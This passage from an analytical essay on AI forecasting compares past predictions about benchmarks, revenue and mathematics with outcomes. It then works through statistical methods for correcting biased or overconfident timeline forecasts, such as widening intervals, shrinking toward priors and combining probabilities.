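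The reversals of 2025 and 2026 fit overreaction better, but two reversals are too few to establish it. The test averages over many questions, while timeline forecasts mostly concern one event that hasn't happened yet.

Surveys weaken the test further because different people answer each time. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away in aggregate, and those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. If a tenth of the respondents, all from the North American group, were replaced by researchers from the Asian group, the combined date could move about four years earlier without anyone changing their mind, and the test would count that as movement. Averaging can also hide movement, since one person's increase cancels another's decrease.

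The questions also change between surveys. Some respondents are asked for probabilities 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, so each survey covers different calendar years, and analysts have to estimate the missing probabilities from fitted curves. Müller and Bostrom's milestone was easier to reach than HLMI, so the later date in the 2016 survey doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

LEAP avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people again. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means the technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 means the technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About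 three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. These larger changes partly cancel out in the averages, and a survey with a new sample each year could not have distinguished them from a change in who answered.

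## How accurate have AI forecasts been when they could be checked?

No one can check forecasts of human-level AI yet, but many of the people who made them also predicted test scores, company revenues and progress on particular tasks, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Researchers' forecasts from 2016 were about right on average. Most forecasts made since 2022 underestimated progress, especially in mathematics, though forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have transformed the economy by now.

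### Researchers' forecasts from 2016

The 352 researchers who put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a top-forty hit. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked these estimates in February 2023. The survey called a task feasible if a leading lab could get AI to do it in less than a year, so Levermore scored the forecasts as if they covered 5.5 years instead of 6.5.

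By Levermore's count, AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.19 on the yes/no scale. Over this period, moving all their dates later or earlier would have made the score worse. Dates 1.2 times as far away would have scored 0.25, and dates 1.5 times as far away 0.26. Dates 1.2 times as close would have scored 0.21, and dates 1.5 times as close 0.27.

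The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance would also have expected nine successes, and would have scored 0.22. Another version of the scoring by Levermore (2023) gives the researchers 0.21, which is hardly better. They had some insight, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, but this was a single shuffle. AI improved faster than they expected at writing text and code and more slowly at games and robotics, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

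This scoring covers only the respondents who gave dates. The others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and none of those dates had arrived by 2023. As with HLMI, this second group often gave later forecasts. Of the ten tasks Levermore compared, it expected five later than the first group did, three at the same time and two earlier. The good result on timing may therefore be partly due to which half of the survey could be scored first.

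The ten-year forecasts came due in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a full new scoring. Levermore's check came only a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so it missed most of the recent progress. At least one of the later forecasts put the date too late. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers expected AI to beat people at writing high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were writing good ones years before that. The blogger Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, jokes that the only people who foresaw the AI revolution were the 352 experts in this survey. That gives them too much credit, because they got the overall pace right for six years but were little better than a flat guess at predicting which tasks AI would master.

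### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI progress one year ahead. Most of the 421 respondents were fairly junior people who worked on or studied AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they project a company's current rate of sales over a full year.

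| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
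| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. But respondents who answered later had a large advantage. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, during the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The second figures in the table are o3's scores. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score on FrontierMath was, before 2025 began, already higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of that year.

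The respondents' largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and the companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would give $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

Respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each, but three related questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score it.

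People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. This result can't show whose HLMI dates are better. Some people expect HLMI late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly. Others expect scores to rise quickly but think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work, and a year of rising scores doesn't contradict their view.

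A few people with very early AI timelines did well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. The list includes only staff who agreed to publish their names, so it may leave out worse results. All three did worst on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

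In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes far more capable than people, both within 2027. It gave figures for benchmarks, computing power, revenue and other measures at specific dates, so people could later compare the scenario with what happened.

The scenario's own creators did the first check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measure moved relative to the scenario. Overall, it estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario's events would take about eighteen months.

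The story's accuracy varied a lot by measure. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by the middle of 2025, compared with 85% in the story. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, rather than in June as the story had predicted.

The overall figure also depends on how the group combined these results. A plain average of all fifteen predictions would have been 75%. Seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. For one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the result was 104% when compared with the trajectory from the group's forecasting model. It was 66% when compared with the graph originally published with the scenario, which contained an error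 and showed a faster trajectory.

In the summer of 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, and used 75% to project dates. By then it had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure may not mean that progress had sped up. By November, though, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that the story doesn't reach until five months after that.

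A pace of 65% is good evidence about the AI 2027 scenario, but weak evidence that the group's forecasts were biased towards early dates. As Todd notes, the scenario described the path the group thought most likely, not their median forecast. Anyone with a distribution as lopsided as Kokotajlo's should expect events to run later than their most likely path more often than earlier.

### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

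LEAP's forecasts, which come from a much wider group of experts, generally predicted slower progress than has occurred. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with what has happened so far. The last row uses a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. It gives the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the best AI system completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Experts' median forecast | Outcome so far |
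|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the programming score that experts had expected for 2030. That score applies to one set of problems, and the test's problems change over time. Todd gives an even higher result, 53% by the end of 2025. The METR forecast nearly came true while its survey was still open. The best system could handle 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR published the 3.1-hour result before it closed on 11 May, as the Forecasting Research Institute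 notes.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, scored his own predictions in October 2026. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panelists expected a lower score, but AI passed 32% within months. Todd attributes his errors partly to a change in the pace of AI progress, which had sped up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a figure halfway between what the old and new paces implied, but the faster pace continued.

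Splitting the difference was a reasonable way to handle that uncertainty, because the same forecasts would have been too high if progress had slowed to its earlier rate. Todd's other mistake was easier to avoid. He hadn't fully appreciated that benchmark scores tend to multiply when they are low, so a rise from 2% to 4% should lead people to expect a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

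Todd's article is one well-informed participant's review of forecasts he selected, not a systematic sample. But its main result matches that of the 2022 tournament, in which both experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated AI's benchmark scores.

### Company leaders

Todd says AI company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and that they were only slightly early. Someone who assumed that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

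*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks bold public predictions, reports worse results. By September 2026, the site had settled five predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

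The two accounts differ mostly in how they treat predictions that come true late. The website counts a prediction as wrong if the event misses the deadline, whether it happens three months later or never. It also picks the most attention-grabbing claims, which are more likely to be wrong. Any collection of public predictions has some selection bias, and the yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* calls its own list a convenience sample.

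It's also unclear whether Todd's rule applies to longer forecasts. An event promised in six months that takes eighteen is a year late, but it has also taken three times as long as promised. If a leader expects human-level AI in five years, adding a year gives six years, while tripling the wait gives fifteen. We can't tell from short-range promises which adjustment is better.

### The largest miss

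The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved math problems as its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Few forecasters expected AI to solve another soon. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem of that rank until about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the remaining six, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics.

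The median researcher was therefore out by about 28 years on a forecast of 29. Other groups were closer, but they still expected a much longer wait:

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | Same question | 20% by 2030 |
| 17 Metaculus users | AI solves one on its own and a journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |
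| Todd, 2025 | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |

The experts disagreed widely about 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance by then, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), users gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, so they saw a fair chance of an early solution even though their median date was far off.

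The LEAP figures look worse than they were because of how the question defined a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed that a solution counted only once the Clay Institute accepted it. Acceptance requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general agreement among mathematicians. He gave a 2% chance for 2027 almost entirely for that reason. By the same rule, the Navier–Stokes solution can't count before late 2028. The only earlier solution took seven years to be accepted, so this one could miss the 2030 deadline.

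The LEAP experts' 20% chance of a solution by the end of 2030 works out to roughly 4% a year if they ignored the two-year wait. If they allowed for it, the solution had to come by the end of 2028, and the figure is roughly 6% or 7% a year. Either way, a solution within about a year of the survey was unlikely on their view but not astonishing. The same is true for the top forecasters who gave a 5% chance as late as the summer of 2026.

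The mathematics forecasts look biased because so many of them, including those on FrontierMath and the Olympiad, missed in the same direction. Todd had expected a gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Mayland knew that tasks people find extremely hard are sometimes easy for machines, and he tried not to let the fame of the problems influence him too much. He gave AI a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median.

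Mayland's main reason for going higher was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At the beginning of 2025, Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. A different company solved one about two months after that. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a prediction the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Here the people whom many forecasters discounted as promoters were right. But they also made many other claims, so judging them by the ones people remember would be a mistake.

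### Were the forecasters too sure?

In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers to write down predictions about AI so they could check them later. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that many people are very confident about where AI is going and would have been just as confident five years earlier. This describes overprecision, but it is based on Carlini's conversations with people.

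Few AI forecasts given as ranges have been scored. Of Todd's five LEAP forecasts, three have so far had outcomes inside his interval, and the other two were much too low. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated person would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now thinks is happening. That is a clearer warning, but it is a single case.

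*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* offers indirect evidence about accuracy. It combined all the experts' ranges into one distribution for each question, and found that about 49% of the variance came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. A typical expert's forecast was therefore only about 70% as wide as the panel's (the square root of 0.49). Some experts may have had good reason to be surer than the panel, but a reader who can't tell which ones should use the panel's wider spread, whether AI progress later turns out fast or slow.

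Even that range would have been too low in places. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for FrontierMath in 2030, a level that AI passed four years early. Wider ranges would have given the actual outcome more probability, but higher medians would have helped more. Because the misses were all too low, we can't cleanly separate overprecision (ranges that were too narrow) from bias (forecasts that were consistently too low).

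### Capability, revenue, adoption and the economy

Whether AI forecasts have been too high or too low depends on the subject. Revenue forecasts have been too low, even those by people who expected a great deal from AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd estimates that it had reached $100 billion by July. AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast may not prove too low, as his median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

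Adoption at work was closer to what forecasters expected. Most thought AI would assist with about 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The error was small in percentage points but large relative to the forecast.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, but this was easy to get right, because a forecast of "no change" would have scored just as well. Predictions about politics and public opinion have had mixed results. Respondents to the AI Digest survey greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem. The State of AI Report (2026), which grades its own predictions each year, gave itself partial credit for predicting that opposition to data centres would affect the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, and some critics of data centres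 won primaries.

The errors in capability forecasts matter most for AI timelines, but benchmark scores measure capability imperfectly. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. A system can beat human experts on the test without being able to replace them. Revenue is a useful second measure because customers pay for work they find valuable. It grew even faster than forecasters expected.

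HLMI also includes physical work, which most of these forecasts do not cover. Robotics was one of the areas where AI progressed more slowly than researchers expected in the 2016 survey. A correction based on mathematics and coding could therefore be right for AI that automates office work but too large for HLMI.

### How many independent misses are there?

AI has exceeded many recent forecasts, but these results are not independent pieces of evidence. The same few models set the records on most benchmarks, and Epoch AI suggests that scores on different tests may largely reflect one underlying level of capability. Better models also attract more customers, which raises revenue. And as Todd's explanation implies, many forecasts from early 2025 depended on the single question of whether the faster trend would continue.

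Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information correlated cases contain. If *n* errors all have a correlation of *r* with each other, their average is only as informative as this many independent errors:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts give as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred give slightly less than 2 would. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts. But if it is anywhere near that high, adding more benchmarks from the same year has little value.

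How strongly a run of missed forecasts suggests bias depends on how independent the forecasts are. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that forecasters are biased, meaning that AI would beat their median forecast 90% of the time instead of 50%. If AI then beats ten independent forecasts in a row, the reader should be about 99% sure of the bias. If those ten forecasts provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the reader should be about 45% sure.

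Forecasts from different periods are more independent of each other. Researchers' 2016 forecasts showed no overall bias over the next six years. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected much slower AI progress than occurred over the following three years. Forecasts for 2025 were close on benchmarks, at least among people who answered after the news about o3, but too low on revenue. Forecasts for 2026 again underestimated progress, by a large margin in mathematics. The last three periods overlap and cover the same rapid advance in language models, so they provide perhaps two independent pieces of evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI progress, compared with one earlier period that showed no bias.

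That is moderate evidence for a bias in short-range forecasts of what language models can do. Forecasts about machines in the physical world would be a more independent test. LEAP's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024. Mayland expected 2.2%, because he thought regulation and manufacturing would slow their deployment. The question measures adoption as well as ability, but a large miss in either direction would be better evidence about whether forecasters have a general bias than another record in mathematics would.

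## What correction does a poor track record call for?

If past forecasts were biased in one direction, that is a reason to shift the next forecast the other way. Weak discrimination, meaning that the forecasts did little to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't, is a reason to give the next forecast less weight and another estimate more. Overprecision is a reason to widen the forecast's range. One correction can raise the probability that human-level AI arrives soon while another lowers it, so it matters which one a reader applies.

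### One forecast, corrected in different ways

Suppose an expert's median forecast for human-level AI is 10 years away, with an 80% interval from 5 to 20 years. The ends of the interval are half and twice the median, so it is symmetric in ratios, though not in years. A simple way to describe such a forecast is to assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

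An 80% interval on a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle. Here that distance is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, so one standard deviation is 0.69 / 1.28 = 0.54. A wait of 3 years is ln(3/10) = −1.20 from the middle, or 2.2 standard deviations below it. About 1% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the expert's forecast implies about a 1% chance of human-level AI within 3 years. The same method gives a 2% chance that it takes more than 30 years.

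| Forecast | Median wait | 80% interval | Within 3 years | More than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 10 years | 5 to 20 | 1% | 2% |
| Shifted later (every wait doubled) | 20 years | 10 to 40 | 0.02% | 23% |
| Shifted earlier (every wait halved) | 5 years | 2.5 to 10 | 17% | 0.05% |
| Widened (standard deviation doubled) | 10 years | 2.5 to 40 | 13% | 15% |

Widening the forecast moves probability from the middle to both ends, which raises the chance that human-level AI arrives by any date before the median and lowers it for any date after. Arrival within 3 years becomes about ten times as likely, while the chance of arrival within 20 years falls from 90% to 74%. Someone who argues that human-level AI is very unlikely in the next few years because experts are overconfident therefore has the effect of this correction backwards.

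Widening the forecast leaves the median at 10 years but raises the average wait from about 12 years to 18, because very long waits pull the average up. Two people could therefore disagree about whether widening made the forecast "later" only because one is using the median and the other the average.

### Does past bias predict future bias?

Shifting a forecast to offset past bias helps only if the bias continues. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on the US government's yearly projections of 18 quantities, such as gas prices and electricity sales. They measured the errors of projections up to 2002, then used such errors to correct the projections published from 2003 to 2014.

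Moving each projection by the typical past error usually made it worse, and clearly helped for only two quantities, coal production and home energy use. Using past errors only to set the width of the forecast worked much better. Kaack and colleagues drew a bell curve around the government's figure, with a standard deviation taken from past errors. For all 18 quantities, this gave better probabilities than the range between the government's highest and lowest scenarios, which contained only 14% of the actual values. The government hadn't attached a probability to those ranges, but anyone who read them as the likely limits would have been badly misled.

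The projections were also less accurate than a "no change" forecast for 10 of the 18 quantities, which is a reason to discount them. All of this evidence comes from one agency and about thirty years of projections, and the test period happened to favor "no change" because several trends had flattened. Still, it fits the mixed record of technology forecasts, where the size of past errors has been a better guide than their direction.

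### How to turn coverage into a widening factor

If 80% intervals contain the truth less than 80% of the time, a short calculation shows how much wider they should have been. The US finance chiefs' intervals for stock market returns contained the actual return 36% of the time. On a bell curve, an interval that catches 36% of outcomes reaches only 0.47 standard deviations either side of the middle, when it should reach 1.28. The widths must therefore grow by this factor:

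1.28 / 0.47 = 2.7

Intervals that captured 60% of outcomes would need to be 1.5 times as wide, and intervals that captured 50% would need to be 1.9 times as wide. A separate check on the finance chiefs' factor gives a similar result, since the historical spread of returns that Ben-David and colleagues report was 2.9 times as wide as the chiefs' average interval.

Applying a factor of 2.7 to the expert's forecast for human-level AI widens the 80% interval to 1.5–67 years. The chance of arrival within 3 years rises to 21%, and the chance that it takes more than 30 years rises to 23%.

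This calculation assumes that the errors are unbiased, independent and shaped like a bell curve, and that the forecasts in the record resemble the one being corrected. Each of these assumptions can fail.

Bias is the most serious problem, because coverage doesn't show which way the forecasts missed. Suppose the expert's intervals have always had the right width, but events took about 2.4 times as long as predicted. Those intervals would also have caught 36% of outcomes. The forecast should then move later, which makes arrival within 3 years almost impossible. If events had instead arrived 2.4 times as fast as predicted, the forecast should move earlier, and the chance of arrival within 3 years would be 28%. So the same coverage figure is compatible with a near-term chance of roughly zero, 21% or 28%, and anyone using it has to check whether the misses fell on both sides.

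The factor is unstable when the same shocks affect many forecasts at once. The finance chiefs were all forecasting a single market, and their 59% coverage in the calmest quarters gives a factor of only 1.6, while their 24% coverage after mid-2011 gives 4.2. A few years of AI benchmark results could produce a similarly misleading figure, because the same few models drive them.

Large errors are also more common than a bell curve predicts. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old physical measurements with much more precise recent ones. For instance, the electron mass accepted in 1961 was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value. In three sets of measurements from particle and nuclear physics, 15% to 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, while a bell curve predicts 5%. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times as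 many as a bell curve predicts.

Shlyakhter's explanation is that scientists misjudge their own uncertainty by differing amounts. Some error bars are about right and others are far too narrow, and a mixture of narrow and wide bell curves has long tails. To catch 95% of outcomes, intervals for physical measurements would have to reach about 3.8 stated standard deviations either side of the middle, instead of the usual 1.96. For national populations and US energy use, where the errors were more extreme, the same formula gives about eight. That last figure is rough, because the forecasters published only "low" and "high" values, which Shlyakhter had to assume marked a 68% interval. Because of the long tails, widening a forecast enough to fix its 80% interval will probably still leave too little probability on the most extreme dates.

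Errors can also be larger in one direction than the other. Shlyakhter got a better fit by treating the two directions separately, and the same can be done with a timeline. If a record showed that events sometimes came much sooner than forecasters' intervals, but rarely much later, the expert's interval might become 2.5 to 20 years instead of 2.5 to 40. The chance within 3 years would still rise to 13%, but the chance of waiting more than 30 years would stay at 2%.

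The last assumption is that a correction measured at one horizon also works at another. US economists are overconfident about growth one to two years ahead but slightly too cautious about growth a few quarters ahead, so a correction factor taken from their shortest forecasts would narrow the longer ones when they need widening. Most of the AI forecasts that people have been able to score looked no more than three years ahead, and we have no long record for human-level AI, as we do for technology costs, to show how errors grow with the horizon.

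### How far should a forecast move towards the prior?

When an expert can't tell quick projects from slow ones, their forecasts should be discounted, because widening the range won't fix the problem. Discounting requires a prior, which is an estimate made without the expert's judgment about the particular case. A natural choice is the time similar projects have taken.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, set out a procedure for this and illustrated it with a publisher. Suppose the publisher expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so they rescale this to a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

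2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6

They use this as a rough stand-in for the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The forecast should then keep only 60% of its distance from the average:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

If the publisher had no ability to tell good sellers from bad ones, the best forecast for every book would be 4,000.

Someone who follows this procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, and human-level AI would be one. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can predict a few exceptional successes only by also predicting many that never happen. That is a good reply for publishers, who put out many books and lose money on each one they wrongly expect to succeed. It is weaker for a single event with very large consequences, where a reader may care less about the best single guess than about the whole distribution of possible outcomes.

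Kahneman and Tversky treat width separately. They doubt that telling people to spread their intervals does much good, because people don't know how far to go. Instead, they start from the spread of outcomes among similar cases and narrow it according to the correlation *r* between predictions and outcomes:

width for this case = width for similar cases × √(1 − *r*²)

A correlation of 0.4 between predictions and outcomes narrows the interval by only 8%. This relationship between correlation and interval width is a useful check when nobody has a record of an expert's intervals, as with human-level AI. Suppose that similar technologies had a median wait of 40 years and an 80% interval from 10 to 160, which is twice as wide as the expert's on a logarithmic scale. To justify the narrower interval, the expert's predictions would need a correlation of 0.87 with the outcomes. The hospice doctors'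 predictions had a correlation of 0.28, even though they were predicting something far more familiar.

Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. They also gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with hardly any similar cases to learn from, and the arrival date of human-level AI is surely another.

### Two ways to combine an expert with a prior

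We can use that 40-year median, with its interval of 10 to 160 years, as the prior and combine it with the expert's widened forecast. Two reasonable methods of combining them both give a median of 20 years, but their probabilities for the next 3 years differ by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Median wait | 80% interval | Within 3 years | More than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, widened | 10 years | 2.5 to 40 | 13% | 15% |
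| Prior | 40 years | 10 to 160 | 0.8% | 60% |
| Combined as independent signals | 20 years | 7.5 to 53 | 0.7% | 30% |
| Average of the probabilities | 20 years | 3.8 to 105 | 7% | 38% |

One method treats the expert's forecast and the prior as independent estimates and weights each by one divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The weights are equal here, so the combined median is halfway between 10 and 40 on the logarithmic scale, which is √(10 × 40) = 20. Two independent estimates are more precise together than one alone, so the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √2. A date gets a high combined probability only if it is plausible under both the forecast and the prior. Under the prior, 3 years is very implausible, so its combined probability is under 1%.

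The other method averages the two probabilities. The chance within 3 years is then halfway between the expert's 13% and 0.8%, or about 7%. This is the right calculation if one of the two sources is correct and there is an even chance that it is the expert.

The widths differ because the methods treat disagreement differently. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the formula for an average of probabilities:

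variance of the average = average variance + variance of the centres

In the example, this is 1.17 + 0.48 = 1.65. The disagreement between 10 and 40 years makes the combined forecast wider than either source's forecast, whereas combining signals makes it narrower than both.

Independent signals can justify an answer outside the range of the original opinions, as with the three people who had separate evidence about a treaty. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example showing that the answer also depends on where the experts started. If two experts start at 50% and separate evidence moves each of them to 25%, each has found evidence of three to one against. Their combined evidence is nine to one against, so the chance is 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, each would have found evidence of three to one in favor, and the combined chance would be 50%.

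This method fails if the sources share information. An expert who says "10 years" has probably already considered how long other technologies took, so adding a prior based on the same history would count it twice. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that a full Bayesian calculation is the ideal way to combine forecasts, but people use it less because it is hard to estimate how likely each forecaster was to give a particular answer for each possible outcome.

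Howerton and colleagues used a simulated epidemic to test a related choice, between averaging the probabilities and averaging the values. In a timeline, averaging the values means averaging the dates at which each source reaches 10%, 50% and so on. This treats disagreement as noise, as combining signals does, but without the extra narrowing. The models disagreed about whether immunity fades. If it doesn't, the disease dies out after one wave, and if it does, infections continue and the total may be twice as high. Averaging the values put much of the probability on totals in between, which neither assumption predicted. Averaging the probabilities scored better in 84% of simulated outcomes.

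The result changed for the size of the epidemic's peak, where fading immunity hardly mattered and the models mostly disagreed about how fast the disease spreads. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, averaging the values scored better 71% of the time. The simulation can't show how often real disagreements are of each kind, because the researchers chose what was true in it. Much of the disagreement about human-level AI seems closer to the dispute over immunity. People differ about whether current methods can produce human-level AI at all, so a date in the middle may fit neither view, which favours averaging the probabilities.

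Evidence also suggests that averaging values keeps too much of the experts' overconfidence. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that the result is always narrower than an average of the probabilities, although it may still be the better forecast. But in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) found that the method failed a standard statistical test of accuracy in 28 of 49 studies of expert judgment. For AI surveys, a plain average of the dates is useless. In the 2023 data that Adamczewski analysed, the average answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years away, because of a few enormous answers.

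In the worked example, averaging the dates on the logarithmic scale gives a 4% chance within 3 years. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives about 3%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that this method can give three outcomes 32.5% each when one of them must happen, so the probabilities add up to only 97.5%. Commenters reply that the method has been more accurate than a plain average of the probabilities on real yes/no questions from Metaculus. Averaging log odds works best when very low probabilities reflect real knowledge, and badly when they come from overconfidence.

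The widening has to come first, whichever method the reader chooses. In the signals method, an expert who states half the proper standard deviation gets four times the proper weight. Without widening, the combined median would be 13 years instead of 20, so the expert's overconfidence would cancel most of the discount. If the reader averages the probabilities instead, skipping the widening would cut the chance within 3 years from 7% to 1%.

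### How much does the choice of prior matter?

The example used a 40-year prior for convenience, but nobody knows the right prior for human-level AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to build one by asking what someone should believe if they knew only when the research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it hadn't yet succeeded. His milestone is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

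His starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events with an unknown but constant chance. Davidson counts each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as one failed attempt. In its simplest form, his more general version needs only one further number, the chance of success in the first year. If that chance was 1 in *N*, and *n* years have failed, then:

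chance within the next *T* years = *T* / (*N* + *n* − 1 + *T*)

Laplace's rule sets *N* at 2. After 64 failed years, it gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of success between 2020 and 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson considers this absurd for an ambitious research project, and replaces the first-year chance of 1 in 2 with one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

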